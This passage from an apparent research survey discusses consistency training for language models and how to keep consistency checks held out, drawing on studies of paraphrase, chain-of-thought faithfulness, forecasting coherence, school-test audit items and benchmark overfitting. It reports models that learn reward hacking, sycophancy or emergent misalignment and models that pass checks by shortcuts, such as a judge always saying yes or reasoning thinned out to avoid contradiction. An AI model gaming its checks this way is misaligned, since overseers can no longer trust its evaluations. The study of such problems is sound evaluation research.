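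Even for Gemma, greater consistency doesn't mean more correct verdicts. Liao and colleagues point out that the guidelines come with no correct answers, and that they could just as well have trained the separate judgments to match the more lenient verdicts on the full set. Either choice would produce a consistent judge, but one would be stricter than the other.

### New subjects and new formats

The earliest of these experiments kept the relation type fixed and changed the subject matter. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words, gives the same answer to paraphrases such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". They used 328 phrasings for 38 kinds of fact. They call each kind of fact a relation, but the relation type between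 questions was always paraphrase.

Elazar and colleagues trained BERT on only three kinds of fact: the original language of a work, the network that first broadcast it, and what something is named after. They added a loss that penalized BERT for giving the candidate answers different probabilities under different phrasings. They excluded facts about locations from training because these are so common in the collection that they would have leaked into the test. On 25 other kinds of fact, the share of phrasing pairs with matching answers rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and accuracy rose from 45.6% to 47.4%.

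A control version trained on the same sentences without the consistency loss reached 60.9%, so the loss itself added about 3 of the 5.8 points gained.

They also kept the consistency loss but dropped the ordinary training in filling in words. Consistency on the 25 kinds of fact rose to 80.8%, but accuracy fell to 16.9%. Always naming the most common answer for each kind of fact would have been 24.4% accurate and perfectly consistent. Someone who reserved these 25 kinds of fact for evaluation and looked only at paraphrase violations would have picked the worst model in the experiment.

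The transfer did not extend to question answering. When Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned the more consistent model to answer questions about a passage, it did no better than ordinary BERT on either the original questions or reworded ones. The relation was still paraphrase, so the benefit of training on a relation can disappear when the task changes. Fine-tuning may also have overwritten what the model had learned, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

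In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the format of the questions but kept the content. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice exam questions in law and medicine. In a pilot run, rewarding only the final answer made the model more accurate, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen answer grew from 7% to 31%. They therefore had a second, general-purpose model read the reasoning and list the options the reasoning supported, and they penalized the trained model if the list didn't match its final answer. A short first stage taught the trained model to discuss one option at a time so that the second model could follow its reasoning.

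Their complete method also breaks up exam questions and regroups the options into new questions to vary the training data. One of the new test formats did the same, so it wasn't really new for the complete method, and a version trained without regrouping gives a cleaner test. Averaged over both subjects and two new formats (regrouped options, and options judged one by one), that version's reasoning matched its answer in 92.3% of responses, compared with 74.8% after ordinary training. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent rose from 39.3% to 45.5%.

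On open-ended questions, the same version did worse than ordinary training. Its word-overlap scores against reference answers were 23.6 in law and 18.3 in medicine, compared with 26.6 and 19.4 for ordinary training. The complete method scored higher than ordinary training in both fields, which suggests that the improvement on these questions came from the regrouped questions, not the consistency reward. However, word overlap is a crude measure of quality.

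### New relation types

In *Self-CTRL* and the other experiments so far, the evaluation relation was the same as the training relation. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained on one relation type at a time and measured the effect on the others. They studied whether a model's answer really depends on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Four of their measures alter this text and compare the answers:

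- Early Answering cuts the reasoning short. The answer should change.
- Adding Mistake inserts an error and lets the model continue from there. The answer should change.
- Filler Token replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols. The answer should change.
- Paraphrasing rewords the first part and lets the model continue. The answer should stay the same.

Each measure sets a condition on two related answers and doesn't require knowing the correct one, so the measures work like the relation types in forecasting. The violation is how far the probability of the original answer moves in the wrong direction.

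For each training question, Sun and colleagues had a model write several chains of thought and scored them on one measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer the best over the worst. They repeated this for three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, which gives 12 trained models for each measure. The next table adds up the results from both question sets. Each entry covers 36 cases, and about 18 would be improvements if training on one measure had no systematic effect on the others.

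| Measure | Another measure improved after training on this one | This one improved after training on another |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 25 of 36 | 28 of 36 |
| Adding Mistake | 21 of 36 | 21 of 36 |
| Filler Token | 24 of 36 | 28 of 36 |
| Paraphrasing | 26 of 36 | 19 of 36 |

Training on one measure improved another in 96 of 144 cases. Training on Paraphrasing usually improved the other three measures, but training on the others improved Paraphrasing only about as often as expected by chance. A developer who wants an evaluation relation that training doesn't affect would therefore do better to reserve Paraphrasing than Filler Token.

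Sun and colleagues suspect that some measures work against each other, because training on Adding Mistake made Paraphrasing worse in 8 of 12 cases. This alone is weak evidence, since a fair coin lands heads at least 8 times in 12 flips about one time in five.

Their experiment with merged models is better evidence for the suspicion. They combined the weight changes of Llama 3.1 8B models, each trained on a different measure, two at a time. All six combinations scored higher than the original model on the three measures where the answer should change. All six scored worse on Paraphrasing, even the three that included the model trained on it. For example, merging the Early Answering and Filler Token models raised the Early Answering score from 0.12 to 0.38, but moved the Paraphrasing score further from the ideal of 0, from −0.022 to −0.040.

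The changes in Paraphrasing are small, but they have a plausible cause. If an answer depends more heavily on the written reasoning, any change to that reasoning can change the answer, even a harmless rewording. A model that changed its answer after every alteration would do well on the other three measures and badly on Paraphrasing, and a model that ignored its own reasoning would do the reverse. No such simple habit does well on all four measures, so it is useful to split relations with opposite demands between training and evaluation.

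Elazar and colleagues mention a pair of this kind but do not train on it. A consistent model should give the same answer to two phrasings of the same fact, but different answers to "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". Testing their paraphrase-trained model on such pairs would show whether it had learned to recognize when two sentences mean the same thing or only to ignore differences in wording.

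Transfer did not always weaken as the measures became less alike. Sun and colleagues used a further measure that leaves the text alone and changes the model's weights to make it forget the knowledge behind one step of the reasoning. If the answer changes, the model was using that step. Although this measure looks quite different from the four text-based ones, training on it improved them in 47 of 55 cases, and training on them improved it in 40 of 48. The text-based measures improved one another less often.

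Overlap between the measures may explain this. About 95% of the chains that passed the weight-based measure were also faithful by the text-based ones, so the two kinds of measure often reward the same chains despite their different designs. A developer can check for this overlap before training by scoring the same outputs on both measures.

General improvement could also explain these results. Sun and colleagues compared each trained model with the model it started from. On one of the two question sets, accuracy also rose in every configuration, by 6 to 8 percentage points on average. Training on randomly chosen chains might have improved some of the measures too. The 96 improvements are therefore better read as an upper limit on how much training for one measure improved the others.

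### Whether consistency training made the models sounder

Lin and colleagues counted how many correct and incorrect answers came with consistent reasoning, so we can calculate the likelihood ratio that is missing for forecasters. Here the ratio applies to single answers instead of whole models, with "correct" in place of "sound". The table compares ordinary training with the complete method on their 2,114 law questions.

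| Training | Correct answers that pass | Incorrect answers that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 58.4% | 1.32 | 0.55 |
| With the consistency reward | 96.5% | 91.1% | 1.06 | 0.40 |

After ordinary training, 58.5% of all answers were correct, compared with 65.0% of those with consistent reasoning. After training with the consistency reward, 56.4% of all answers and 57.8% of the consistent ones were correct, so passing the check was now almost no evidence that an answer was correct. Failing it had become stronger evidence of an error. Few answers were still inconsistent, but only 34% of them were correct, compared with 44% after ordinary training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the consistency reward, and the regrouped questions could account for part of the change.

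The reasoning itself may have improved a little. Experts who had passed the relevant professional exams rated samples of 50 responses, and the average correctness score rose from 3.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

That improvement depended on a capable checker. A 7-billion-parameter model detected 94% of the inconsistencies that a much larger model found, while one with 1.5 billion parameters detected 40%. When Lin and colleagues used the smaller model to assign the rewards, the trained model wrote simpler and more superficial reasoning. Leaving out the first training stage had a similar effect even with the larger checker. When a model makes fewer claims in its reasoning, its final answer has less to contradict, so a checker that measures only contradictions will score this as a success.

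Pres and colleagues improved soundness more clearly with rules than with coins. They had a model state in a few sentences how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and then trained it to follow the rule it had stated. Its failure rate on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. A model that said it refuses everything, and then did, would also be consistent and pass HarmBench, so Pres and colleagues checked harmless requests too. Refusals of those did not rise substantially.

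Instead training the stated rules to match the behavior made the rules much more accurate. A separate model that read them could predict refusals on new requests 92% of the time, up from 36%. This made the trained model easier to audit but not safer, since an accurate description of harmful behavior is just as consistent as an accurate description of good behavior.

Africa and Mani found no such clear improvement across their 108 models, each deliberately given one of four flaws. Of their seven methods, the two that worked best on reward hacking reduced it in 80% of runs, and the two that worked best on emergent misalignment reduced it in about 75%. In emergent misalignment, a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving risky financial advice, starts to behave badly in general. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions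 in only 12 to 42% of runs. The methods had no systematic effect on the fourth flaw, a reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews.

Bias-augmented consistency training, one of the seven, seems designed to prevent this kind of sycophancy. Chua and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. It records the model's answer to a plain question and trains the model to give the same answer when the question contains a misleading cue. In Africa and Mani's version, the cue was a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The method assumes that the model's answer to the plain question is sound, but the sycophantic models' answers often were not.

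Several of Africa and Mani's methods generate k answers from the model being trained, score them and train on the one with the highest score. They also proved that this makes a flaw more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to contain it, and less common if they are less likely to. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are flawed and the method picks one of three. If flawed answers always score higher, the chosen answer is flawed whenever at least one of the three is, which happens in 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of cases. If they always score lower, the chosen answer is flawed only when all three are, which happens in 0.3³ ≈ 3% of cases. If the score is unrelated to the flaw, the figure stays at 30%.

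A developer can measure this link before training by scoring a sample of answers and checking them for the flaw. Africa and Mani did this and found little or no relationship in most cases, even where the flaw later changed a great deal. Most of the effect therefore came from something other than the choice of answers, probably from training the model on its own text, which had reduced reward hacking even without any selection.

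### What could explain the differences

These studies used different models, measures and training methods, so any explanation that covers all of them is partly conjecture. The best-supported one is that consistency training needs an anchor that ties the answers to the world, and not only to each other. Elazar and colleagues tested this directly by removing the ordinary training, and accuracy collapsed. In the coin experiment, the anchor was the model's existing flips. An anchor isn't enough, though, because Liao and colleagues also fixed one side of the relation, the separate judgments, and Qwen3-8B still settled on saying yes.

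That failure suggests the available shortcuts matter too. A judge can satisfy the training relation most of the time by always saying yes, but no constant answer is right for coins with different biases. This is consistent with the forecasting checks that a model can pass by always answering 50%. But nobody has varied the shortcut while keeping the model and the training the same, so the shortcut's role in these results is a conjecture.

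The training method probably affects transfer as well. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, teaching a model to prefer better chains over worse ones raised the measures by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.013 for imitating the best chains. Liao and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that judges they trained to imitate consistent answers generalized poorly to new scenarios, so they used rewards instead. Imitation may teach a model what consistent answers look like but not what makes them consistent. The evidence is thin, though, and imitation was enough to produce some of the large changes that Africa and Mani observed.

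Transfer depends on the starting model as well as on the relations. On one question set, training on one text-based measure improved another in 75% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% for Qwen2.5-7B and 54% for Gemma3-4B. The first two models are nearly the same size, so size can't fully explain the differences. A reserved relation that stayed independent in one model may not stay independent in another, so a developer has to measure transfer again for each new model.

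The table orders the main results by how far the evaluation was from training. Most of the large, reliable gains are near the top, where the relation type stayed the same, with HarmBench as the exception.

| Study | What the researchers trained | What they tested | Degree of separation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pres and colleagues | Stated probabilities of 40 coins | 10 other coins | Instances | R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64 |
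| Liao and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B | Agreement between verdicts on 57 rules together and separately | 500 new scenarios | Instances | Inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5% |
| Liao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | The same | 500 new scenarios | Instances | Inconsistency fell, but the judge almost always said yes |
| Elazar and colleagues | Paraphrase, on 3 kinds of fact | 25 other kinds of fact | Subject matter | Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, or to 60.9% without the consistency loss |
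| Lin and colleagues, without regrouping | Agreement between reasoning and answer | Two new question formats | Format | Consistency was 92.3%, compared with 74.8% after ordinary training |
| Elazar and colleagues | Paraphrase, on 3 kinds of fact | Reworded questions about a text | Format and task | No gain |
| Sun and colleagues | One text-based measure | The three others | Relation type | Improved in 96 of 144 cases |
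| Sun and colleagues | The weight-based measure | Text-based measures | Family | Improved in 47 of 55 cases |
| Lin and colleagues, without regrouping | Agreement between reasoning and answer | Quality of open-ended answers | Kind of measurement | Slightly worse than ordinary training |
| Pres and colleagues | Behavior that follows the model's stated rules | HarmBench | Kind of measurement | Failures fell from 15.0% to 0.5% |
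| Africa and Mani | Seven kinds of consistency | Four deliberate flaws | Kind of measurement | Reward hacking mostly fell, sycophancy mostly rose |

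## Rotating checks and generating new ones

Each new version of a model needs checks that weren't used in its training. A language model can write thousands of new instances of a known relation type, but new relation types are scarce. Paleka and colleagues used ten, and three of those imply the other seven. A developer can therefore replace instances after every training run but has to use relation types sparingly.

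### How a generator makes fresh instances

Paleka and colleagues built a pipeline that turns ordinary forecasting questions into check instances in six steps:

1. Collect base questions, each with a title, a text that explains how the question will resolve, and a resolution date.
2. Have GPT-4o write related questions, such as the negation of one base question or a combination of two.
3. When a relation type combines base questions, keep only combinations of questions that are relevant to each other.
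4. Have a language model reject any instance whose questions lack the intended logical relation.
5. Ask the forecaster each question separately.
6. Compute the violation.

Over 500 base questions came from Metaculus and Manifold. All were due to resolve between May and mid-August 2024 and did resolve in that period. GPT-4o discarded questions with problems such as unclear criteria or a title that didn't fit the text, which left 242. A language model wrote another 2,621 questions from news articles. Articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to most of these questions would have been yes. To reduce this bias, a language model changed key details, such as who or what the question was about.

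A language model generated 1,000 questions that resolve by 2028. It received six sample questions to imitate and tags such as "Brazil" and "NBA" to vary the topics. Questions about the future are the safest choice for judging a new model, because it can't have read how the events turned out.

The relevance filter in step 3 removes questions like whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. A language model scored 2,000 possible combinations, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each relation type. Unrelated questions make weak checks. If P has no bearing on Q, the chance of Q given P equals the chance of Q, so a forecaster can pass a conditional probability check by ignoring the condition and multiplying two numbers.

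A full test had 500 instances of each relation type, or 5,000 in total. One instance of each type contained 30 questions altogether, so the test required 15,000 forecasts if the forecaster answered every question anew. OpenAI's o1-preview was too expensive for this, so the researchers gave it only 50 instances per type. A measured failure rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 50 instances and under 3 with 500.

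Paleka and colleagues also built 3,000 instances from 900 of the questions about the years up to 2028, and published them with the code. They describe this set as a prototype for a continual benchmark, and mention that Ezra Karger and others had introduced a forecasting benchmark that updates automatically. Continual updating matters because training for consistency doesn't require answers, so a developer could train on all 3,000 instances today, even though some of the answers won't be known until 2028. To get new instances for a model trained after publication, an evaluator would have to run the pipeline again.

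### What faulty instances cost

Some generated instances will be faulty even after verification. Let e be the share of faulty instances, f the model's failure rate on valid ones, and h its failure rate on faulty ones. The measured failure rate is

r = (1 − e)f + eh.

For a perfectly consistent model, f = 0 and r = eh. If 5% of instances are faulty, this model can appear to fail 0 to 5% of the time, depending on how often a faulty instance is counted as a failure.

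The same formula limits f to between (r − e)/(1 − e), or zero if that is negative, and r/(1 − e). When Paleka and colleagues corrected forecasts on paraphrase at run time, the measured failure rate on paraphrase fell to 3%. If 5% of those instances were faulty, the true rate could be anything from 0 to 3.2%, and further improvement would be impossible to measure. For the negation correction, which left a failure rate of 9%, the range would be 4.2 to 9.5%. The pipeline's published error rate of under 5% is for the labels that record how the news questions resolved, so it doesn't settle how many instances are faulty.

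Faulty instances also tend to penalize the better model. Suppose the generator treats "Will the companies announce a merger by June?" and "Will the companies complete a merger by June?" as paraphrases. A forecaster that correctly distinguishes the two questions gives the second a lower probability and fails the check, while one that doesn't gives both the same probability and passes.

Verification removes many faulty instances, but it also makes errors. Suppose 20% of generated instances are faulty, and the verifier rejects 80% of those along with 5% of the valid ones. Of every 100 instances, 4 faulty and 76 valid ones remain, so 5% of the approved instances are faulty. A second verifier with the same error rates would reduce this to about 1%, but only if its errors were independent of the first one's. Two copies of the same language model are likely to misread the same questions.

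People therefore still have to read a sample. Yuan and colleagues read 50 groups per relation type, which only put an upper bound of 5.8% on the error rate. To lower that bound to 1%, they would have had to read 299 groups per type without finding a fault. Reading only the failures takes less work. If a model fails 5% of 500 instances, someone can check all 25 failures by hand.

### What fresh instances can and cannot rule out

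A model can't have memorized its answers to questions written after its training ended, but it can still apply a rule it learned in training, such as that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to one.

Running the pipeline again also reproduces the generator's style, which the model may have learned to recognize. To test for this, a developer can have a person or a different language model write a second set of instances from the same base questions, then give both sets to the model before and after training. Suppose the failure rate falls from 40% to 4% on the usual generator's instances, but only from 42% to 22% on the second set. The gain is 36 percentage points on the usual instances and 20 on the second set, so about 16 points of it depend on the usual generator's style.

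A developer needs a new relation type after training on the old one, to find out whether the model learned more than that rule. The developer also needs one when the failure rate has fallen to about the share of faulty instances, because the check can then no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

### Audit items in school tests

Schools face a similar problem when officials judge them by test scores. Teachers study past tests and prepare students for what recurs often, so scores can rise faster than students' knowledge. Education researchers call this score inflation. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) attribute it, apart from cheating, to two kinds of test preparation.

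Reallocation means moving teaching time to the topics that the test covers. Students may really learn these topics, but the score no longer represents their knowledge of the whole subject. Similarly, a model trained only on negation may learn that rule properly but remain incoherent elsewhere.

The second is coaching, which means teaching details of the test that don't matter for the subject. One preparation book told students to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 on right-triangle questions, because the answers on that test were generally whole numbers. A student who memorizes these ratios can pass without knowing how to use the Pythagorean theorem on any other triangle. A model that has learned GPT-4o's phrasing has learned a similar shortcut.

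Koretz and Béguin describe the gap between test and subject with two sets of weights. If the score ζ is a function of a student's performance π₁, …, πₙ on separate elements, the test weight of element i is

λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ,

or how much the score changes when performance on that element changes. Its inference weight is how much the element matters for what the score is supposed to measure. Suppose a subject consists of 100 equally important skills and a test covers 10 of them. If teaching improves those 10 skills by 20 points each and none of the others, the score rises by 20 points but mastery of the subject rises by only 2.

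Researchers had usually measured score inflation by comparing results with a separate test that schools had no reason to prepare for, such as the National Assessment of Educational Progress in the United States. But officials give that test in only three grades and not every year, and students may not try hard when nothing depends on the result. Koretz and Béguin propose putting audit items into the main test instead. Some cover important content that the test usually leaves out, and others present the usual content in an unfamiliar style. As evidence that style matters, they cite a study of mathematics questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Questions that copied others in both content and style were generally easier than questions that copied only the content.

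Audit items may just be harder than ordinary items, so testers need to know how students would do on both without special preparation. If testers include audit items in the first year, they get this baseline, but teachers can study the audit items too, and nobody knows yet which patterns teachers will exploit. If testers wait a few years, they can aim the audit items at the patterns teachers have exploited, but they lack a baseline for the inflation that has already built up. Koretz and Béguin suggest two ways to deal with this problem. Testers can check whether the gap between ordinary and audit items is larger in schools whose scores rose faster, or they can give both kinds of item to students in a place that doesn't use the test.

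Model developers have an easier solution than schools, which can't test students as they were before coaching, because developers can keep a copy of the model from before training. An evaluator can find recurring patterns in the training data, write audit instances that break them, and run the old copy on those instances to get the baseline.

Audit comparisons have had some success in practice. Koretz and Béguin report an earlier study of Kentucky's state test, which reused some questions from year to year. The researchers checked whether new questions were harder relative to reused ones in schools with larger score gains. They found a modest relationship in three of four mathematics comparisons and none in reading. Because the new questions resembled the old ones, preparation may have helped with both and made the gap look smaller than it should have been. Evaluators who use the old generator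 to write new check instances can expect the same bias.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials of tests with built-in audit items, all in mathematics and covering three grades. The trials examined whether audit items could detect inflation that earlier research had documented. The items worked as expected in many of the trials, despite severe biases toward underestimating inflation. Trials on scores known to be inflated measure how often audit items detect inflation, but researchers would also need uninflated scores to measure how often the items give false alarms.

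Koretz and Béguin consider it impractical to make the whole test unpredictable because that would take too many new questions and make scores hard to compare between years. For consistency checks, language models largely solve the problem of producing new questions, but scores are still hard to compare because one new set of instances may be harder than the last. Running the same untrained model on every set shows how much the sets differ in difficulty.

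Koretz and Béguin also see a political obstacle. Everyone in the school system benefits from rising scores, and audit items can only leave the gains as they are or make them look smaller. They conclude that auditing would require a change in policy or the involvement of an independent party. A developer who wants to report low violations has a similar incentive, which is a reason to let someone else write and keep the audit instances.

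### Rotating relation types through training

One of Koretz and Béguin's designs rotates the audit items. The first year's students take three sets to establish the baseline, and each later year's students take one, so each set returns after a few years. This can work in schools because different students take the test each time. But a model keeps what it has learned, so a relation type that has been used in training isn't new to it again after a few rounds out of use.

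Rotating checks for a model uses up the supply of unused relation types. Suppose a developer starts with ten types in reserve. In each round, they test the model on two types, then add those two to the training to fix the failures they found. Those two types can no longer serve as held-out tests for this model or for any later model that starts from its weights, so the reserve lasts five rounds. A model trained from scratch can start again with all ten, unless its training data include the earlier model's answers or old check instances.

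The order in which the developer uses the relation types matters, because some imply others. A developer who used negation and "but" in the first round and conditional probability in the second could have no logically new type left for the third. The following order gives five useful rounds:

| Round | Relation types tested, then moved into training | Answers that satisfy all earlier types but fail this round |
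|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paraphrase, consequence | No earlier types |
| 2 | And, or | 0.9 for each of two events, 0.5 for both happening |
| 3 | Negation, and-or | 0.6 for every question |
| 4 | But | 0.5 for every question |
| 5 | Conditional probability, chained conditional, expected evidence | 0.5 for a bill passing, 0.9 for the president signing it if it passes, 0.1 for both |

In round 2, the "and" relation requires the probability of both events happening to be at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so 0.5 is too low. Round 4 has only one relation type because "but" is the only one left that doesn't involve conditional questions. The last three types are so closely related that training on any one of them could expose the others.

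This order saves conditional probability, the relation that tracks accuracy most closely overall, for the model that has had the most consistency training. But the developer has to rely on weaker checks in the early rounds. Spillover could also end the rotation early, so the developer would have to measure it after each round.

Inventing more formulas won't extend the rotation much. The negation, "but" and conditional probability relations, applied to every wording, are enough to derive the ordinary rules of probability, so they imply any other condition that coherent probabilities must meet. A logically new relation has to come from outside those rules, for example from comparing a model's forecast with its own prediction of that forecast.

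The developer could also stop the rotation and never train on the last family, using it only to accept or reject models. The family would then stay useful for longer, although repeatedly selecting models with it also makes it less reliable as a check.

### Leaving out one family at a time

A developer who plans to train the final model on every family of relations can still measure how the training method affects untrained relations by first training test models from the same base, each without one family. With families A, B and C, they would train one model on A and B and test it on C, then do the same leaving out B, and again leaving out A. If violations on the left-out family fall and accuracy improves each time, the method appears to teach more than the rules in its training set.

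These results describe the method, and a particular training run can still differ. Suppose the method produces a sound model in nine runs out of ten and a model that has only learned to pass the checks in the tenth. Three test models would all be sound 73% of the time, so the developer would usually see no sign of the problem. Even if the tests could identify every unsound model, three sound models would show only, with 95% confidence, that the method fails in less than 63% of runs. Bringing that limit below 10% would take 29 runs, all producing sound models.

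The test models also differ from the final model, which trains on one more family. The extra family might make shortcuts harder to find, or it might give the model another set of rules to learn without understanding. The checks that the final model passes don't show which happened.

The developer can avoid this by keeping one family out of every training run. For example, they could reserve C, train one test model on A and another on B, and then train the final model on both A and B and test it on C. This takes three training runs instead of four and gives one evaluation result for the model that people will use. However, the final model misses whatever it would have learned from C.

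### Random checks and adversaries

Paleka and colleagues proposed two ways to train on a wider range of checks but tested neither. One is to draw a few relation types at random for each training question, which takes much less compute than using all ten every time and still penalizes a model that always answers 50%.

Random sampling soon uses every relation type. If the developer draws two of the ten types for each question, a given type has only about a 1% chance of not coming up in the first 20 questions. Over 10,000 questions, each type comes up about 2,000 times. A developer who wants to reserve a relation for evaluation therefore has to remove its whole family from the pool before sampling begins.

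Random choice can also help an outside evaluator. Suppose a developer has secretly trained on five of the ten relation types, and the evaluator tests two drawn at random. The chance that both are among the five trained types is 10/45, or 22%, so 78% of the time the evaluator will test at least one that the developer hasn't trained on. The evaluator doesn't need to invent new relation types, but the developer must not learn in advance which two will be tested.

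The other proposal is adversarial training, in which a second AI system writes check instances that it predicts the model will fail. Paleka and colleagues suggest using it to keep a model from becoming consistent without becoming more accurate. Dragonevskiy's betting adversary uses a similar idea.

An adversary makes narrow shortcuts less useful. If the model learns to handle one phrasing of negation, the adversary can switch to another phrasing or relation type. However, it can only penalize inconsistency, so it can't penalize a forecaster whose answers all come from one imagined world.

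An adversary can also search for failures in a finished model, but finding one proves little about the model as a whole. If a model fails on 1% of valid instances, someone who tries 100 at random has a 63% chance of finding a failure, and someone who tries 300 has a 95% chance. An adversary that knows where to look will need fewer. Evaluators should therefore report how many instances the adversary tried as well as the failures it found.

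Faulty instances are a greater problem here than in random testing, because the adversary selects for them. Suppose it searches 1,000 instances, of which 50 are faulty, and the model fails all of the faulty ones and 1% of the valid ones. The adversary will find about 60 apparent failures, and roughly five in six will be the generator's mistakes. These mistakes would do more harm in training than in evaluation, because the model would learn to give the same probability to events that differ.

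After adversarial training, every relation type the adversary could use counts as a training relation, even those it rarely used. A developer can limit the training adversary to certain families of relations and build a second adversary, used only for evaluation, that searches the others.

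## How a reserved check loses value without being trained on

A relation type can lose value as a check even if a developer keeps it out of training. If the developer uses it to choose between models, the winner's score will be too high, though better statistics can limit the error. If someone publishes the check, later models may train on it or on descriptions of it. Training on other relations can also teach unsound models to pass it. In these last two cases, the score may still be accurate, but passing can become weaker evidence that a model is sound, and statistics can't fix that.

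### Choosing the best of many models

Suppose a developer reserves 200 instances of conditional probability and tests 50 models on them. Every model has a true failure rate of 30%, meaning that it would fail 30% of all the instances the generator could write. The rate measured on 200 instances varies by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. The lowest of 50 independent results is on average 2.25 standard errors below the true rate, so the winner appears to fail only about 23% of instances. It looks 7 points better than it is, even though nobody trained on the reserved instances.

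The table gives the average size of this error in percentage points, again for models that all fail 30% of instances.

| Models compared | 200 instances | 800 instances | 5,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 1.8 |

Real scores are correlated because all the models answer the same instances and tend to fail the same hard ones. If the correlation between any two models' scores is 0.5, the error for 50 models and 200 instances shrinks from 7 points to about 5. Shared base questions increase the error. If the 200 instances come in 40 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they contain only as much information as 67 independent instances, and the standard error is 5.6 points.

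Selection is still worthwhile when the models really differ. If their true failure rates vary as much as the chance errors do, the best-scoring of 50 models is about 5 points better than the average model. Its score makes it look about 10 points better, so the developer would overstate how good it is.

Companies have selected models this way on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few preferred companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. On a standard Elo scale, voters would prefer a model with a 50-point lead about 57% of the time.

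The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of instances and report its score on another. The second score is unbiased if the developer looks at it only once and publishes it regardless of the result. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, uses one part of its test data for the public ranking during a contest and another for the final ranking. A developer who can generate fresh instances can score every winner on a new set, but instances that people have written or vetted will run out.

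### When earlier scores shape later models

The calculation for 50 models assumes that the developer built them all before seeing any scores. More often, a developer sees a score, changes something and tests again. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how misleading the scores can then become by describing an attack on a contest whose answers are secret zeros and ones. The attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps the lists that get at least half of the answers right, and then submits the majority vote of those lists. After k submissions on n scored answers, the vote beats chance by an amount that grows with √(k/n), but it does no better than chance on other data. The luckiest single list beats chance by only about √(log k / n).

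A developer could do much the same thing without meaning to, by trying 50 small changes to a training method, keeping those that lower the failure rate on a reserved check, and combining them.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a program that lets a developer consult reserved data many times without fitting models to it. The program, Thresholdout, has access to the reserved set and to an open set that the developer can use freely. It works in four steps:

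1. The developer submits a query, which is a function that gives each example a number between 0 and 1. For a consistency check, this can be 1 if the model fails an instance and 0 if it passes, so the average is the failure rate.
2. The program computes the average on both sets.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, the program returns the average on the open set.
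4. Otherwise, it returns the average on the reserved set plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points and a model fails 22% of the open instances. If it fails 24% of the reserved instances, the program returns 22%, and the developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree. If it fails 31%, the program returns a number close to 31% and uses up one unit of the budget. The noise limits how much any single reserved instance can affect the results, so the developer can't use those results to fit later models to the quirks of the reserved set.

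Dwork and colleagues prove that, until the budget runs out, every answer will probably be close to the true average, no matter how the developer chose the queries. For m queries, a tolerance of τ and a probability β of any larger error, the number of reserved instances must grow with

ln(m/β) / τ²

and also with the size of the budget. Because of the logarithm, extra queries cost little as long as the two sets agree. But the constants in the proof are enormous. To answer 50 queries to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10, a developer would need about 51 million reserved instances. Dwork and colleagues preferred simple constants to tight ones, so the program may work well on much smaller sets, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

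Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler because it reports only the lowest failure rate so far. If a new model's failure rate is lower than the published one by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes the new rate, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old rate. If the published rate is 30% and the step is 2 percentage points, a model that fails 29% of instances leaves the rate at 30%, while one that fails 25.5% changes it to 26%. So the developer can't learn anything from small, random improvements.

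In Blum and Hardt's experiments, their attack on 4,000 scored answers strongly biased Kaggle's nearly exact scores but only slightly biased the Ladder's. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 entries from a real Kaggle contest about photo quality. The ranking barely changed, so the protection did the participants little harm.

The Ladder's guarantee is also weak for small sets. After evaluating k models on n instances, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For 50 models and 200 instances, this bound is about 0.36, ignoring constants, or 36 points, which is larger than the failure rate itself. Reducing the bound to 5 points would take about 125,000 instances.

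The Ladder also cannot remove the 7-point error that comes from picking the luckiest of 50 equally good models, because its published score always ends up within about one step of the luckiest result. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can always avoid an error on the order of √(log k / n), even if the developer fixed all the models in advance. The Ladder can keep repeated feedback from making the error much larger, but the developer still needs fresh instances to get an unbiased score for the winner.

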